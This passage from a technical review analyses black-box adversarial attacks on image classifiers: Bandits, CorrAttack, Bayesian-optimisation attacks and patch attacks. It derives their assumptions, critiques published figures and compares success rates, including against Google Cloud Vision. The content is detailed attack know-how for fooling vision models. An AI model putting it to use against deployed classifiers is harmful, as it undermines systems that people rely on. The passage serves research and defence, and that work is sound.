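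The conference version of the paper contains indirect evidence that gradients stay similar along Bandits' own path. Ilyas and colleagues plotted the cosine between the attack's guess and the true gradient, averaged over 100 images, and report that both versions of Bandits had a higher cosine than NES. If each Bandits round had multiplied the gradient's similarity by 0.9, the useful part of the sum could never exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten rounds' worth, while the noise would keep growing with $\sqrt{n}$. Without any reduction in the number of coordinates, the cosine would peak at about 0.004 after a dozen rounds and fall to 0.0006 after 1,000. Even the peak is well below the 0.014 expected of an ℓ∞ NES estimate from 50 pairs. Gradients on Bandits' path must therefore share a common direction for much longer than ten rounds.

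The cosines are still small. The highest marks on the plots' vertical axes are 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 0.2 for ℓ2, and the horizontal axes run to 10,000 queries, so even an estimate built up over the whole attack remains nearly perpendicular to the true gradient.

### How old measurements fade

In the two-coordinate example, $v$ = (6, 2) after two rounds. If the gradient then turns from (3, 1) to (1, 3), the direction (1, −1) has slope −2 and adds (−2, 2), while the direction (1, 1) still has slope 4 and adds (4, 4). Each further pair of rounds therefore adds (2, 6), and $v$ goes to (8, 8), then (10, 14), then (12, 20). The outdated (6, 2) stays in the total but becomes a smaller share of it.

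The attack therefore adapts more slowly the longer it has run. Here, two rounds of new evidence balanced two rounds of old, but after 1,000 rounds with the old gradient, balancing them would take another 1,000. Multiplying $v$ by 0.99 before every update would fix this delay, because a measurement 100 rounds old would count for 37% of a new one. But the attack would then have fewer measurements to average, and for an Inception-v3 image the cosine could not rise much above 0.03 even if the gradient never changed. Neither update rule in *Prior Convictions* includes such a factor, and neither does the code from Royal Bank of Canada.

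The choice of loss can itself reduce the influence of early measurements. *bandits.py* uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Its gradient is roughly proportional to one minus that probability, so it may be fifty times larger when the classifier gives the true class, "dog", a probability of 0.50 rather than 0.99. Each correction is proportional to the measured slope, so measurements from the start of the attack, when the classifier is most confident, carry little weight later.

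However, one implementation detail makes old information last longer. *bandits.py* rescales both candidates to length one before using them, which matches the definition of $\ell_t$. The difference $F_+ - F_-$ then depends only on the part of the gradient perpendicular to $v$, and is inversely proportional to the length of $v$. Under the additive rule, $v$ tends to grow, so later corrections have less effect.

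Under the exponentiated rule, contrary evidence of the same total size brings the running sum, and therefore the value, back to zero, just as it would under addition. This holds even though a value near 1 hardly responds to new evidence. The exception is when $v$ gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. Then $1 - p$ is zero, and no later update can change $v$.

Bandits cannot directly detect when its guess has become useless. The slope along $v$ would show this, but the effect of $v$ cancels in $F_+ - F_-$. History-PRGF, an earlier method that Cheng and colleagues analyse, also reuses its last estimate but makes one extra query per step to measure the slope along it. It then weights the old direction by this new slope, so the old direction drops out immediately if the slope has fallen to zero.

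Cheng and colleagues prove how much of an old estimate's value survives a step. Let $C$ be the squared cosine between the estimate and the gradient before the step, and $D$ the squared cosine between the same estimate and the gradient afterwards. Let $r$ be the step size as a fraction of the best fixed step size for a function of that smoothness. Then

$$D \ge (1 - r)^2\,C.$$

With $r = 0.1$, at least 81% of the squared cosine remains. With $r = 0.5$, at least 25% remains, and with $r = 1$ there is no guarantee. A step of the best size may make all the useful progress along the estimated direction, so the slope along it can be zero at the new image, and the old estimate is then no longer useful. This result covers History-PRGF, whose steps are proportional to the measured slope, but doesn't directly apply to Bandits, which takes fixed-length steps.

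Tests on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, fit this account. Cheng and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 500 images with and without reusing the old estimate. Reuse lowered the median number of queries from 777 to 484 (38%) with a step size of 0.2, and from 1,596 to 572 (64%) with a step size of 0.1. Much of the benefit of reuse in these tests came from making up for steps that were too short.

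### What the bandit framework contributes

The adversarial bandit formulation that Ilyas and colleagues use allows the loss to change arbitrarily, so the attack may change the image, and with it the gradient, after every action. If each gradient were unrelated to the last, the bandit problem would still be well defined, but carrying $v$ from one step to the next would be useless. The attack needs gradients that change slowly, and the evidence that they do comes from the cosine measurements, not from the bandit formulation.

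The paper proves no regret bound for the attack and no bound on the number of queries it needs to succeed. Its theorems concern the equivalence of NES and least squares and the optimality of least squares. They don't cover the latent vector, the update rules or the alternation between updating $v$ and moving the image. Cheng and colleagues' convergence theorems don't provide the missing bounds either, since they apply to History-PRGF on smooth convex functions.

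The usual regret bounds for learners that follow an estimated gradient do not directly apply, because they require convex losses and $\ell_t$ as defined above is not convex. With a single coordinate and a gradient of 1, it jumps from 1 to −1 as $g$ increases through zero. Removing the division by $\|g\|$ would make the loss linear, and therefore convex, but the bound would still compare the attack with the best single direction in hindsight (static regret). If the gradient turned through all directions during the attack, no single direction would work well.

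*Prior Convictions* uses the bandit framework mainly as a way to update its gradient estimate from two measurements. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) summarises the attack only by its two priors, which is a fair explanation of its efficiency.

### Fewer coordinates to remember

The data-dependent prior is the expectation that neighbouring pixels have similar gradient values. To test it, Ilyas and colleagues took the gradients of 5,000 random ImageNet images, divided each gradient into square tiles, and replaced every value with its tile's average. The cosine similarity between the averaged gradient and the original stayed relatively high even for large tiles.

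The attack uses this by storing one value of $v$ per tile and colour. It enlarges $v$ to full size when it changes the image and shrinks the corrections to match. With tiles 6 pixels wide, $v$ for an Inception-v3 image has only 7,500 values, one for each of three colours in a 50 × 50 grid of tiles.

Unlike the time-dependent prior, this one can't go out of date during an attack, because it concerns each gradient separately. It also makes the time-dependent prior easier to satisfy, because the gradient doesn't have to stay constant for as long. Suppose again that the averaged gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the full one. If the gradient stayed constant, a tiled guess would reach a cosine of 0.06 with the full gradient after about 113 rounds, compared with 1,000 without tiles.

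Like ZOO's 32 × 32 grid, tiles can rule out the fine detail needed to attack some images.

### Results with one prior and with both

Ilyas and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, using at most 10,000 queries per image. They limited the perturbation to 0.05 under ℓ∞ and 5 under ℓ2. The table gives their results for Inception-v3.

| Norm | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, all successes | Mean queries, images NES solved |
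|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandits, time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandits, both priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| ℓ2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| ℓ2 | Bandits, time prior | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| ℓ2 | Bandits, both priors | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

Under ℓ∞, the time prior alone roughly halves the failure rate and uses 30% fewer queries on the images NES solved, although the mean query count over all successful attacks does not fall. The effect is much weaker under ℓ2, where the prior saves 18% of queries on the images NES solved and lowers the failure rate by four percentage points.

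Adding the tiles helps more than adding the memory did. On the images NES solved, it cuts the remaining queries by 42% under ℓ∞ and 59% under ℓ2, and under ℓ2 it accounts for most of the drop in failures. The comparison doesn't include an NES attack with tiles but no memory, so we can't tell how much the memory still contributes once the attack uses tiles.

The paper's text overstates some of these gains. It reports a sixfold reduction in failures for ℓ∞ and a threefold reduction for ℓ2, but the table gives factors of 4.8 and 2.2. It also reports that Bandits is five times as query-efficient as NES under ℓ2 on the images NES solved, but the table gives 2.9. The experiment is also harder to repeat because the preprint and the conference version report the same ℓ∞ results but list different values for $\gamma$, 1.0 in one and 0.01 in the other.

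The conference version adds two comparisons. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Bandits with both priors lowered the ℓ∞ failure rate from 22% to 0.6% for Inception-v3 and from 27% to 18% for VGG16. In the comparison with AutoZOOM on ImageNet, Bandits ran until it had succeeded on every image, averaging 4,455 queries with the time prior and 2,297 with both priors. The better version of AutoZOOM averaged 14,914. AutoZOOM limits only the average ℓ2 change over all images, so its figure is the average number of queries it needed to get within the same limit.

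In one ImageNet result, Bandits failed more often than NES. Attacking VGG16 under ℓ2, Bandits with both priors failed on 17.2% of images, while NES failed on 11.6%. Bandits averaged 594 queries on the images it solved but 1,219 on the images NES solved, close to NES's own average of 1,244. The higher Bandits average makes sense if it counts each failure as the maximum of 10,000 queries. Bandits must have failed on at least 6.3% of the images NES solved, and counting those failures at the maximum gives an average of about 1,190. Ilyas and colleagues tuned Bandits' settings on Inception-v3 and kept them for the other classifiers, so the higher failure rate may be due to poor tuning for VGG16. But they did the same with NES, and its settings transferred better.

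Researchers still use the attack. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), for example, adapts it as one of six score-based methods. But within a year of the attack's publication, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly reported that SignHunter, which uses neither prior, failed less often and needed fewer queries.

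## Choosing which image block to change

The Bandits attack has far too many arms to keep a separate record for each. *CorrAttack* (Huang, Huang and Zhang, 2020) returns to a short list of arms, as in the slot-machine problem. It divides the image into square blocks, treats each block as an arm, and uses past queries to predict which block to change next.

### Blocks as arms

Huang and colleagues describe their attack as a time-varying contextual bandit, meaning a contextual bandit whose rewards may change from round to round. The state is the current image $x_t$. An arm is one block in one colour channel, so a 224-pixel image with 32-pixel blocks has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 arms. Playing an arm means shifting every value in the block by the same amount and submitting the result. The attack keeps the change only if the margin loss $L$, computed here from logits, goes down. The reward is the fall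 in loss,

$$r_t = L(x_t) - L(x_{t+1}),$$

which is zero after a rejected change because the image stays as it was. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make every reward zero or negative.) The attack's model learns from the raw change in loss, before any rejection, since a change that makes matters worse also reveals something about its block.

The attack has two versions. CorrAttack-Diff queries a block twice, once shifted up by $\eta = 0.03$ and once shifted down, and takes the better of the two. CorrAttack-Flip allows only two values for each block, $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. It starts by giving every block a random sign, then flips blocks between the two values, using one query per attempt. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each flip changes a block's value by 0.1. Flip takes this restriction from the Parsimonious attack, which searches the same patterns with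 a lazy greedy rule and no learned model.

Both versions start with 32-pixel blocks. When the model no longer predicts a worthwhile improvement from any block, the attack splits each block into four and continues from the same image with a new model. The published settings go down to 2-pixel blocks, but Huang and colleagues report that most attacks end in the early stages.

### Predicting a block's reward

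The model uses four features of each block: its row, column, colour channel, and score on the first principal component of the image's blocks. This component is the pattern of pixel values along which the blocks differ most, and the score measures how much of that pattern a block contains. Row and column matter because the data-dependent prior implies that neighbouring blocks should have similar rewards.

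These features stay fixed while the attack works at one block size, even after it changes a block. The attacker can use them to apply what it learns about one block to another. Unlike the lamp on the slot machine, which lit up before a payout, they don't indicate whether the rewards have changed since the last measurement.

Gaussian process regression turns the recorded rewards into predictions for untested blocks. It assumes that two blocks' rewards are correlated, and that the correlation falls with the distance $r$ between their features according to a fixed formula, the kernel. CorrAttack uses the Matérn-5/2 kernel,

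$$\rho(r) = \left(1 + \sqrt{5}\,r + \tfrac{5}{3}r^2\right)e^{-\sqrt{5}\,r},$$

which gives a correlation of 0.8 at $r$ = 0.55 and 0.1 at $r$ = 2.2. The attack fits a separate distance scale for each feature. Suppose the expected reward before any measurement is zero, with standard deviation $s$. After one recorded reward $y$, the prediction for another block has mean $\rho y$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. With several records, these become

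$$\mu = k^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2 = s^2 - k^\top K^{-1} k,$$

where $K$ contains the covariances between the recorded blocks and $k$ their covariances with the new one.

The attack then plays the block with the highest expected improvement, the average amount by which its reward would exceed the best reward on record, counting a shortfall as zero:

$$\text{EI} = \sigma\left[\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma) + \varphi(\gamma)\right], \qquad \gamma = \frac{\mu - r_{\text{best}}}{\sigma}.$$

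Here $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density. A block can score well because its predicted reward is high or because the prediction is uncertain.

For example, suppose $s$ is 0.1 and the attacker has tested the block over the dog's head and recorded a reward of 0.12, but has not yet changed the image. A neighbouring block with correlation 0.8 has a predicted reward of 0.096 with a standard deviation of 0.06, so its expected improvement is about 0.014. A distant block with correlation 0.1 has a predicted reward of 0.012 with a standard deviation of almost 0.1. Its expected improvement is about 0.007, so the attacker tries the neighbouring block.

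The head block scores almost zero because its reward is already known, so measuring it again would bring no improvement. This makes sense for finding the highest value of a fixed function, where measuring a good point is enough, but CorrAttack also has to apply the good changes it finds. In the published pseudocode, the attack first measures a sample of blocks without changing any of them, so it may try the neighbours of a block that did well in that sample before changing the block itself.

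### How much one change alters the other rewards

All these predictions depend on rewards the attacker measured on earlier versions of the image. Huang and colleagues argue that the rewards vary slowly, and a short derivation shows the assumptions behind their argument.

Let $e$ be the vector with ones in a given block and zeros elsewhere. The finite difference for that block is

$$\Delta_t(e) = L(x_t + \eta e) - L(x_t - \eta e) \approx 2\eta\, e^\top \nabla L(x_t).$$

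Now the attack shifts another block $e'$ by $-\eta$. To first order, the gradient changes by $-\eta H e'$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The finite difference for $e$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta_{t+1}(e) - \Delta_t(e) \approx -2\eta^2\, e^\top H e'.$$

The paper gives this as $\eta^2 e^\top H e'$, without the factor of −2. Huang and colleagues conclude that the change is much smaller than the original difference. But the original difference is proportional to $\eta$ itself, so a small $\eta^2$ is not enough. What matters is the ratio,

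$$\frac{\Delta_{t+1}(e) - \Delta_t(e)}{\Delta_t(e)} \approx -\eta\,\frac{e^\top H e'}{e^\top \nabla L(x_t)}.$$

Old rewards stay useful only if the steps are small and the interaction $e^\top H e'$ between blocks $e$ and $e'$ is weak compared with the slope for $e$. Suppose the slope is −2 and the interaction is 10. With Diff's step of 0.03, the finite difference changes by 15%. Flip moves each block by 2ε = 0.1, so the interaction changes the reward by about 50%.

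The Hessian is also a poor description of the networks in these tests. They consist mostly of piecewise linear operations, so the Hessian of their logits is zero almost everywhere, and the gradient changes only where a step crosses from one linear piece to the next. The exact effect of a change $a'$ on the result of a later change $a$ is

$$\left[L(x + a + a') - L(x + a')\right] - \left[L(x + a) - L(x)\right].$$

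This holds for steps of any size, and anyone who can query the classifier can measure it from four loss values.

Huang and colleagues' direct evidence is a similar measurement on one ImageNet photograph with ResNet-50. Using 8-pixel blocks and a step of 0.05, they changed the block with the largest finite difference and recomputed the finite differences for all the others. These hardly changed except near the altered block. This supports the claim for one photograph and one altered block, but the blocks were smaller than those the attack starts with. A 32-pixel block has 16 times the area of an 8-pixel one. If the derivatives were uniform across each block, the slope would be 16 times larger, but the interaction between two blocks would be 256 times larger because it sums over pairs of pixels. The relative change in slope could then be 16 times greater at 32 pixels, the block size where most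 of the untargeted attacks probably end.

Small effects can also add up. Ten accepted changes that each altered a distant block's reward by 2% would together alter it by about 6% if the effects had random signs and by 20% if they all had the same sign.

Huang and colleagues attribute the weak interaction to convolution, which combines only nearby values. This makes weak interaction between distant blocks plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Stacking convolutions widens the region that affects each later value, until it can cover most of the image, and the last layers of VGG16 combine information from every position. The rewards for all blocks can also change at once when a different class becomes the strongest rival.

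The argument from convolution doesn't apply to vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and use global attention layers that let every patch directly affect every other. Distant blocks might still interact weakly in a trained transformer, but that would be due to its learned weights. Huang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments used only convolutional networks, so they provide no evidence either way.

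### Two rules for forgetting

CorrAttack has two rules for discarding old observations. The first limits the memory to 9% of the number of blocks, which is about 13 observations for 147 blocks, and drops the oldest observation when a new one would exceed the limit. The second applies whenever the attack accepts a change, and deletes every observation, in all three colour channels, whose row and column differ from those of the changed block by a total of α or less.

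| Block size (pixels) | Arms | Initial sample | Memory limit | α, Flip | α, Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 147 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 588 | 18 | 53 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2,352 | 71 | 212 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 9,408 | 282 | 847 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 37,632 | 1,129 | 3,387 | 3 | 2 |

The counts are for a 224-pixel image and are rounded to whole numbers. Each pass of Flip covers only the blocks that currently have one of the two signs, about half of them at the start.

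With α = 1 and 32-pixel blocks, an accepted flip deletes the records for 15 of the 147 arms, those at the changed block's position and the four positions next to it. If 13 observations were spread evenly over the image, one accepted flip would delete one or two of them, and the model would keep using the rest. The deletion rule therefore works only if blocks two or more positions apart interact weakly.

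The pseudocode stores an observation only when the attack rejects the change, so apart from the initial sample, the model learns only from failures. This also makes the memory limit less effective at removing outdated records. Ten accepted changes in one corner alter the image ten times but add nothing to the memory, so they don't push out any old records from the opposite corner.

The block that Flip has just changed is an exception to slow variation, because its reward drops to zero at once. The deletion rule removes the old record but doesn't store the new reward of zero. In the pseudocode, the block also stays on the list of arms until the pass ends, although a practical implementation would presumably remove it.

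At 32 pixels, the model starts with about four observations and has seven parameters to fit: four distance scales, an overall scale, a noise level and a mean. The attack takes one optimisation step on these parameters per round, so early predictions depend heavily on their starting values. Huang and colleagues say that the attack is not sensitive to its settings, but they report no run with either forgetting rule switched off.

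### Results on ImageNet and Google Cloud Vision

Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 ImageNet images at random and attacked those that each classifier labelled correctly, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell below shows the success rate and mean number of queries for untargeted attacks. NAttack learns a probability distribution over perturbations.

| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
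|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.7%, 700 | 99.2%, 1,178 | 99.7%, 1,074 |
| Bandits | 94.8%, 389 | 96.9%, 433 | 98.1%, 635 |
| NAttack | 100%, 293 | 99.7%, 401 | 100%, 375 |
| Parsimonious | 100%, 365 | 99.7%, 432 | 100%, 387 |
| CorrAttack-Diff | 100%, 389 | 99.9%, 419 | 99.9%, 334 |
| CorrAttack-Flip | 100%, 130 | 100%, 150 | 100%, 113 |

Flip needed about a third as many queries as Parsimonious, the closest comparison because it uses the same two values and initial block size. Diff needed about as many queries as Parsimonious, with slightly more on VGG16 and fewer on the other two networks. Flip therefore needed far fewer queries than Diff, although the slow-variation argument would suggest the opposite because Diff takes smaller steps. However, Diff also uses two queries per attempt and can't move a block by a full 2ε at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size.

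A test at other perturbation limits also gives no sign that larger jumps make the predictions less accurate. On ResNet-50, Parsimonious used 2.5 times as many queries as Flip at ε = 0.04, 2.9 times at 0.05 and 3.6 times at 0.06.

It is unclear how much of Flip's advantage comes from the learned model. Flip begins with random block noise at the full perturbation limit, which may bring some images close to a wrong label before any learning. The paper plots the chosen blocks' reward rank among all blocks, and the attack finds high-ranking ones within a few queries. But the paper doesn't test a version of Flip that starts from the same noise and picks blocks at random, which would have measured the model's contribution directly.

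The targeted results show a larger gap.

| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 80.8%, 4,582 | 52.7%, 5,762 | 64.2%, 5,427 |
| Bandits | 50.6%, 5,379 | 40.2%, 5,672 | 43.5%, 5,434 |
| NAttack | 91.9%, 4,045 | 89.1%, 3,799 | 92.0%, 4,389 |
| Parsimonious | 76.3%, 3,229 | 64.9%, 3,403 | 75.1%, 3,246 |
| CorrAttack-Diff | 88.4%, 3,826 | 81.8%, 4,064 | 91.3%, 3,513 |
| CorrAttack-Flip | 98.1%, 2,191 | 96.4%, 2,531 | 99.4%, 2,019 |

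These averages must cover only successful attacks, because ZOO averaged about 3,000 queries but succeeded on about 1% of images. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the ResNet-50 averages are roughly 2,800 for Flip, 4,480 for NAttack, 5,140 for Diff and 5,720 for Parsimonious.

The Bandits figures need some caution. Huang and colleagues tuned NES and ZOO themselves but ran Bandits with its published settings, which may partly explain why Bandits did worse than NES on targeted attacks. The paper also gives two average query counts for what appears to be the same untargeted Bandits run on ResNet-50, 433 in one table and 694 in another, both with a success rate of 96.92%.

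Location seems to provide most of the useful context. Removing the principal-component score raised Flip's mean query count for targeted attacks on ResNet-50 from 2,531 to 2,682 and lowered its success rate by half a percentage point. Diff's results barely changed.

Against a ResNeXt network trained to resist adversarial examples, Flip succeeded on 79.2% of images with a mean of 1,036 queries. NAttack reached 74.4% with 1,078, Parsimonious 73.4% with 1,529, and Diff 64.9% with 1,599.

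In the test on Google Cloud Vision, each attack tried to remove the top label from the service's answer, using ten images and a budget of 500 queries. Flip succeeded on eight images, NAttack and Parsimonious on seven each, and BayesOpt, an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, on three. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%, so the test is too small to rank the first three attacks. It does show that Flip can work on a commercial service whose classifier the attacker knows nothing about.

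### Modelling the whole perturbation

CorrAttack's observations go out of date because they describe changes to an image that the attack keeps modifying. Bayesian optimisation can avoid this by modelling the loss as a function of the whole perturbation δ, the difference between the submitted image and the clean one. It fits a Gaussian process to the perturbations tried so far and uses an acquisition rule, such as expected improvement, to choose the next. Each perturbation is now an arm, and trying one doesn't affect the loss for any other because the attacker always adds it to the same clean image. If the classifier always returns the same output for the same image, every observation stays valid for the whole attack.

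Bayesian optimisation is difficult to apply to a whole perturbation, which has one dimension for every value the attacker may change. Practitioners have usually kept the method to about 20 dimensions, because a limited number of observations leaves most of a larger space unexplored. CorrAttack's model has only four inputs.

In *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020) reduced the problem by searching coarse perturbations and enlarging them by interpolation. They chose the size of the coarse grid by fitting a Gaussian process to the same queries at several sizes and keeping the size whose model best explained the data. Choosing the size this way takes no extra queries, and it raised the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 from 72% to 87%. They also tried an additive model, which assumes that the loss is a sum of functions that each depend on a separate group of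 coordinates.

Ru and colleagues ran one targeted attack on each of 50 ImageNet images, with a budget of 2,000 queries. The additive model succeeded on 60%, the version that chose its grid size on 32%, and the plain Gaussian process on 16%. GenAttack, a genetic algorithm, reached 12% and needed a budget of 4,711 queries to match the additive model's 60%. The additive model divided a 48 × 48 colour grid, or 6,912 values, into 27 equal groups, so each function still depended on 256 coordinates.

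Bayes-Attack uses a simpler model. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019) searched over perturbations of 48 to 972 values and copied each value across a block of pixels. They chose candidates by expected improvement. They ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, with at most 200 queries per image. Each cell in the table gives the success rate and the mean number of queries.

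| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 15.2%, 152 | 20.3%, 152 | 16.4%, 152 |
| Bandits | 56.6%, 44 | 66.4%, 40 | 62.1%, 45 |
| Parsimonious | 72.3%, 79 | 70.8%, 80 | 60.2%, 84 |
| Bayes-Attack | 74.2%, 17 | 81.6%, 13 | 63.0%, 22 |

Bayes-Attack's median was six queries on all three classifiers, which suggests that the Gaussian process contributed less than the table implies. The attack starts with five random perturbations, so at least half of its successes came by the first candidate the model chose. Shukla and colleagues draw the starting values from a standard normal distribution and clip them to ±0.05, which puts about 96% of them exactly at the limit. The starting perturbations are therefore random block patterns at almost full strength, and these patterns alone may account for much of the success at this budget.

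With more than 1,000 queries, Bandits and Parsimonious overtook Bayes-Attack. A larger budget gives the Gaussian process more data, but apparently not enough to match the other two methods in hundreds of dimensions.

Huang and colleagues compared Flip with both Bayesian attacks on just 20 images, with a budget of 1,000 queries. All three succeeded on every image. Against ResNet-50, Flip averaged 96 queries, BayesOpt 214 and Bayes-Attack 254. On the defended network, the researchers used ten images, and Flip succeeded on six and the others on five each.

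The comparison may also have put Bayes-Attack at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues list its search space as 48 × 48 × 3, or 6,912 dimensions, which is seven times the largest that Shukla and colleagues tried on ImageNet. Without this difference, the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. In Shukla and colleagues' test, 74% of attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded, using a mean of 17 queries. For the overall mean to reach 254, the other 26% would have to average about 930 queries, just under the budget of 1,000.

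The samples were small because the attacks took so much computing time. Choosing and evaluating each query against ResNet-50 took 40.5 seconds with BayesOpt, 3.4 with Bayes-Attack and 0.11 with Flip. At these speeds, 1,000 images would have taken about 2,400 hours with BayesOpt and about 240 with Bayes-Attack. Ru and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their attack only where queries are much more expensive than computation. At Google's old price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, a query that took 40 seconds with BayesOpt would have cost 0.15 cents.

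### High-dimensional Bayesian optimisation in 2026

Recent work has weakened both objections to this approach, which concern the number of dimensions and the computing time. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, replaced the usual flexible Gaussian process with Bayesian linear regression and matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 dimensions. They argue that when there are about as many observations as dimensions, the data can't support anything more complex than a linear model.

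For an image attack, this leads back to gradient estimation. Let the rows of $A$ be the perturbations tried and let $y$ contain their losses, measured from a constant baseline. With a suitable scaling, a plain linear model predicts the weights

$$\hat w = A^\top\left(AA^\top + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} y,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Without noise, this is exactly the minimum-norm least-squares estimate of the gradient, which NES approximates. The plain version failed on most of their benchmarks because it kept choosing points on the boundary of the search space. They fixed this by mapping the inputs onto a sphere before fitting the model. An image attack might suffer less from the original problem, since Flip and Parsimonious search only the corners of the ε-ball and do well there.

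The linear version was still as slow as standard Bayesian optimisation. Doumont, Moss and Hennig (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Optimization Through Linear Models*, report a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times with similar performance, by fitting fewer parameters and choosing the next query without gradients. A similar speed-up would cut BayesOpt's time per query from 40 seconds to between 0.04 and 0.4 seconds, about the same as CorrAttack's. Their method also handles discrete inputs, which would suit perturbations made of blocks at $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. However, the main results of both papers are for general optimisation problems, so the benefit for image attacks remains a conjecture.

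*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) tests a new Bayesian optimiser on image attacks. The optimiser keeps a current image, as a gradient attack does, and infers the gradient there using a Gaussian process over perturbations. It alternates between queries that reduce the uncertainty in that gradient and steps that should lower the loss. Older observations still count, but the kernel gives less weight to those made far from the current image. CorrAttack's model can't weight observations this way because its features describe the block but not the state of the image, so it needs a rule for discarding old observations.

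GRAPE chooses the direction with the largest expected fall in loss, given that the loss falls at all. An earlier method, MPD, chooses the direction most likely to lower the loss. Suwandi and Yin compare two directions that are both 97.7% likely to lower the loss, with expected falls of 2.05 and 0.21. MPD ranks them equally, while GRAPE picks the steeper one. But GRAPE can also favour a direction that is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. For example, a direction whose slope has mean zero and standard deviation 3 would score 2.4, higher than either of the other two.

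In Suwandi and Yin's tests, GRAPE needed an average of 216 queries on MNIST and 341 on CIFAR-10, compared with 719 and 1,123 for the next-best method. Replacing MPD's criterion with the new one accounts for most of the gain on MNIST. The averages come from only ten runs. The table also gives random search a mean of 1,971 queries and a standard deviation of 498 on MNIST, which can't be right as described, because with that mean and a budget of 2,000 the standard deviation could not exceed about 250. The perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.2, four times the one Ru and colleagues used. Suwandi and Yin compared GRAPE only with random search and other Bayesian optimisers, so we don't know how it compares with CorrAttack or Parsimonious.

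## Choosing where to place a patch

CorrAttack shifts the pixels in a block by a small amount, whereas a patch attack replaces them. The new pixels can take any colour, so the attack is limited by the patch's area instead of by ε. A 20×20 patch covers only 0.8% of a 224×224 image but has 42,025 possible positions. The attacker must also choose the pixel values inside the patch.

### Why position and content depend on each other

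A patch can remove evidence for the true class by covering part of the object, and it can add evidence for another class through what it shows. The best place for one effect need not be the best place for the other. Suppose an attacker has two patches for the dog photograph and two places to put them. The clean image has a margin loss of 0.32, and the four combinations give these values:

| | Plain grey patch | Guitar texture |
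|---|---|---|
| Over the dog's ear | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Beside the dog | 0.30 | −0.02 |

An attacker who starts with the grey patch over the ear and changes either its texture or its position, one at a time, gets stuck. Switching to the guitar texture raises the loss to 0.24, and moving the grey patch raises it to 0.30. The classifier gives a wrong label only when the attacker makes both changes at once.

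Position and content interact here, just as two of CorrAttack's blocks do. With the grey patch, the loss is 0.10 lower over the ear than beside the dog, but with the guitar texture it is 0.26 higher. If the difference between two positions were the same for every patch, the attacker could find the best position with any patch and then choose the content.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted ready-made patches onto ImageNet photographs at points two pixels apart and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. At random positions, a 50-pixel patch optimised for the class "plate" fooled the classifier on 39% of images, and one optimised for "electric guitar" fooled it on 32%. At the best position for each image, the plate patch succeeded on 84% of images and the guitar patch on 94%. An attacker who chose the patch with the higher success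 rate at random positions would therefore have the weaker one for a thorough search of positions.

Some of a position's value carries over from one patch to another. Kimhi and colleagues used a separate network to outline objects and put each patch where it covered as much of the object as possible. This raised the success rate from 39% to 46% for the plate and from 32% to 36% for the guitar without any queries to the target, but the best position does far better.

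The benchmark paper describes complete grids for 50,000 images, ten patches and three sizes, which would take roughly 15 billion classifier evaluations, but it reports about 110 million. The success rates above may therefore come from a small subset of the images.

### PatchAttack: a new policy for each patch

An early answer to this joint search came from Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, who used reinforcement learning. Their attack trains a small network, the agent, that outputs probabilities for a sequence of choices. The agent picks a position in the image, then one of 30 prepared textures for a class, then the part of that texture to copy. The attack submits the patched image and, for an untargeted attack, computes the reward

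$$r = \ln(1 - p_y),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. If a patch lowers "dog" from 0.62 to 0.30, the reward rises from −0.97 to −0.36. Training makes sequences with above-average rewards more likely. Because each choice can depend on the ones before it, the agent can learn that a texture works well at one position and badly at another.

If one patch isn't enough, the attack keeps it in place and trains a new agent to add another. All of an agent's trials therefore start from the same image, so the expected reward of each combination of position and texture stays fixed while that agent learns. But each new agent starts without the experience of the previous one.

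With up to eight patches, each covering 2% of the image, the attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on 1,000 images from 72.8% to 0.3%. On average, it used 983 queries and the patches covered 3.1% of the image. The patches' content mattered most in targeted attacks. Single-colour patches made the classifier predict the target class on 25.9% of images, while up to ten textured patches of 2% each did so on 97.6%, using 15,728 queries on average.

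### Patch-RS: alternating small changes

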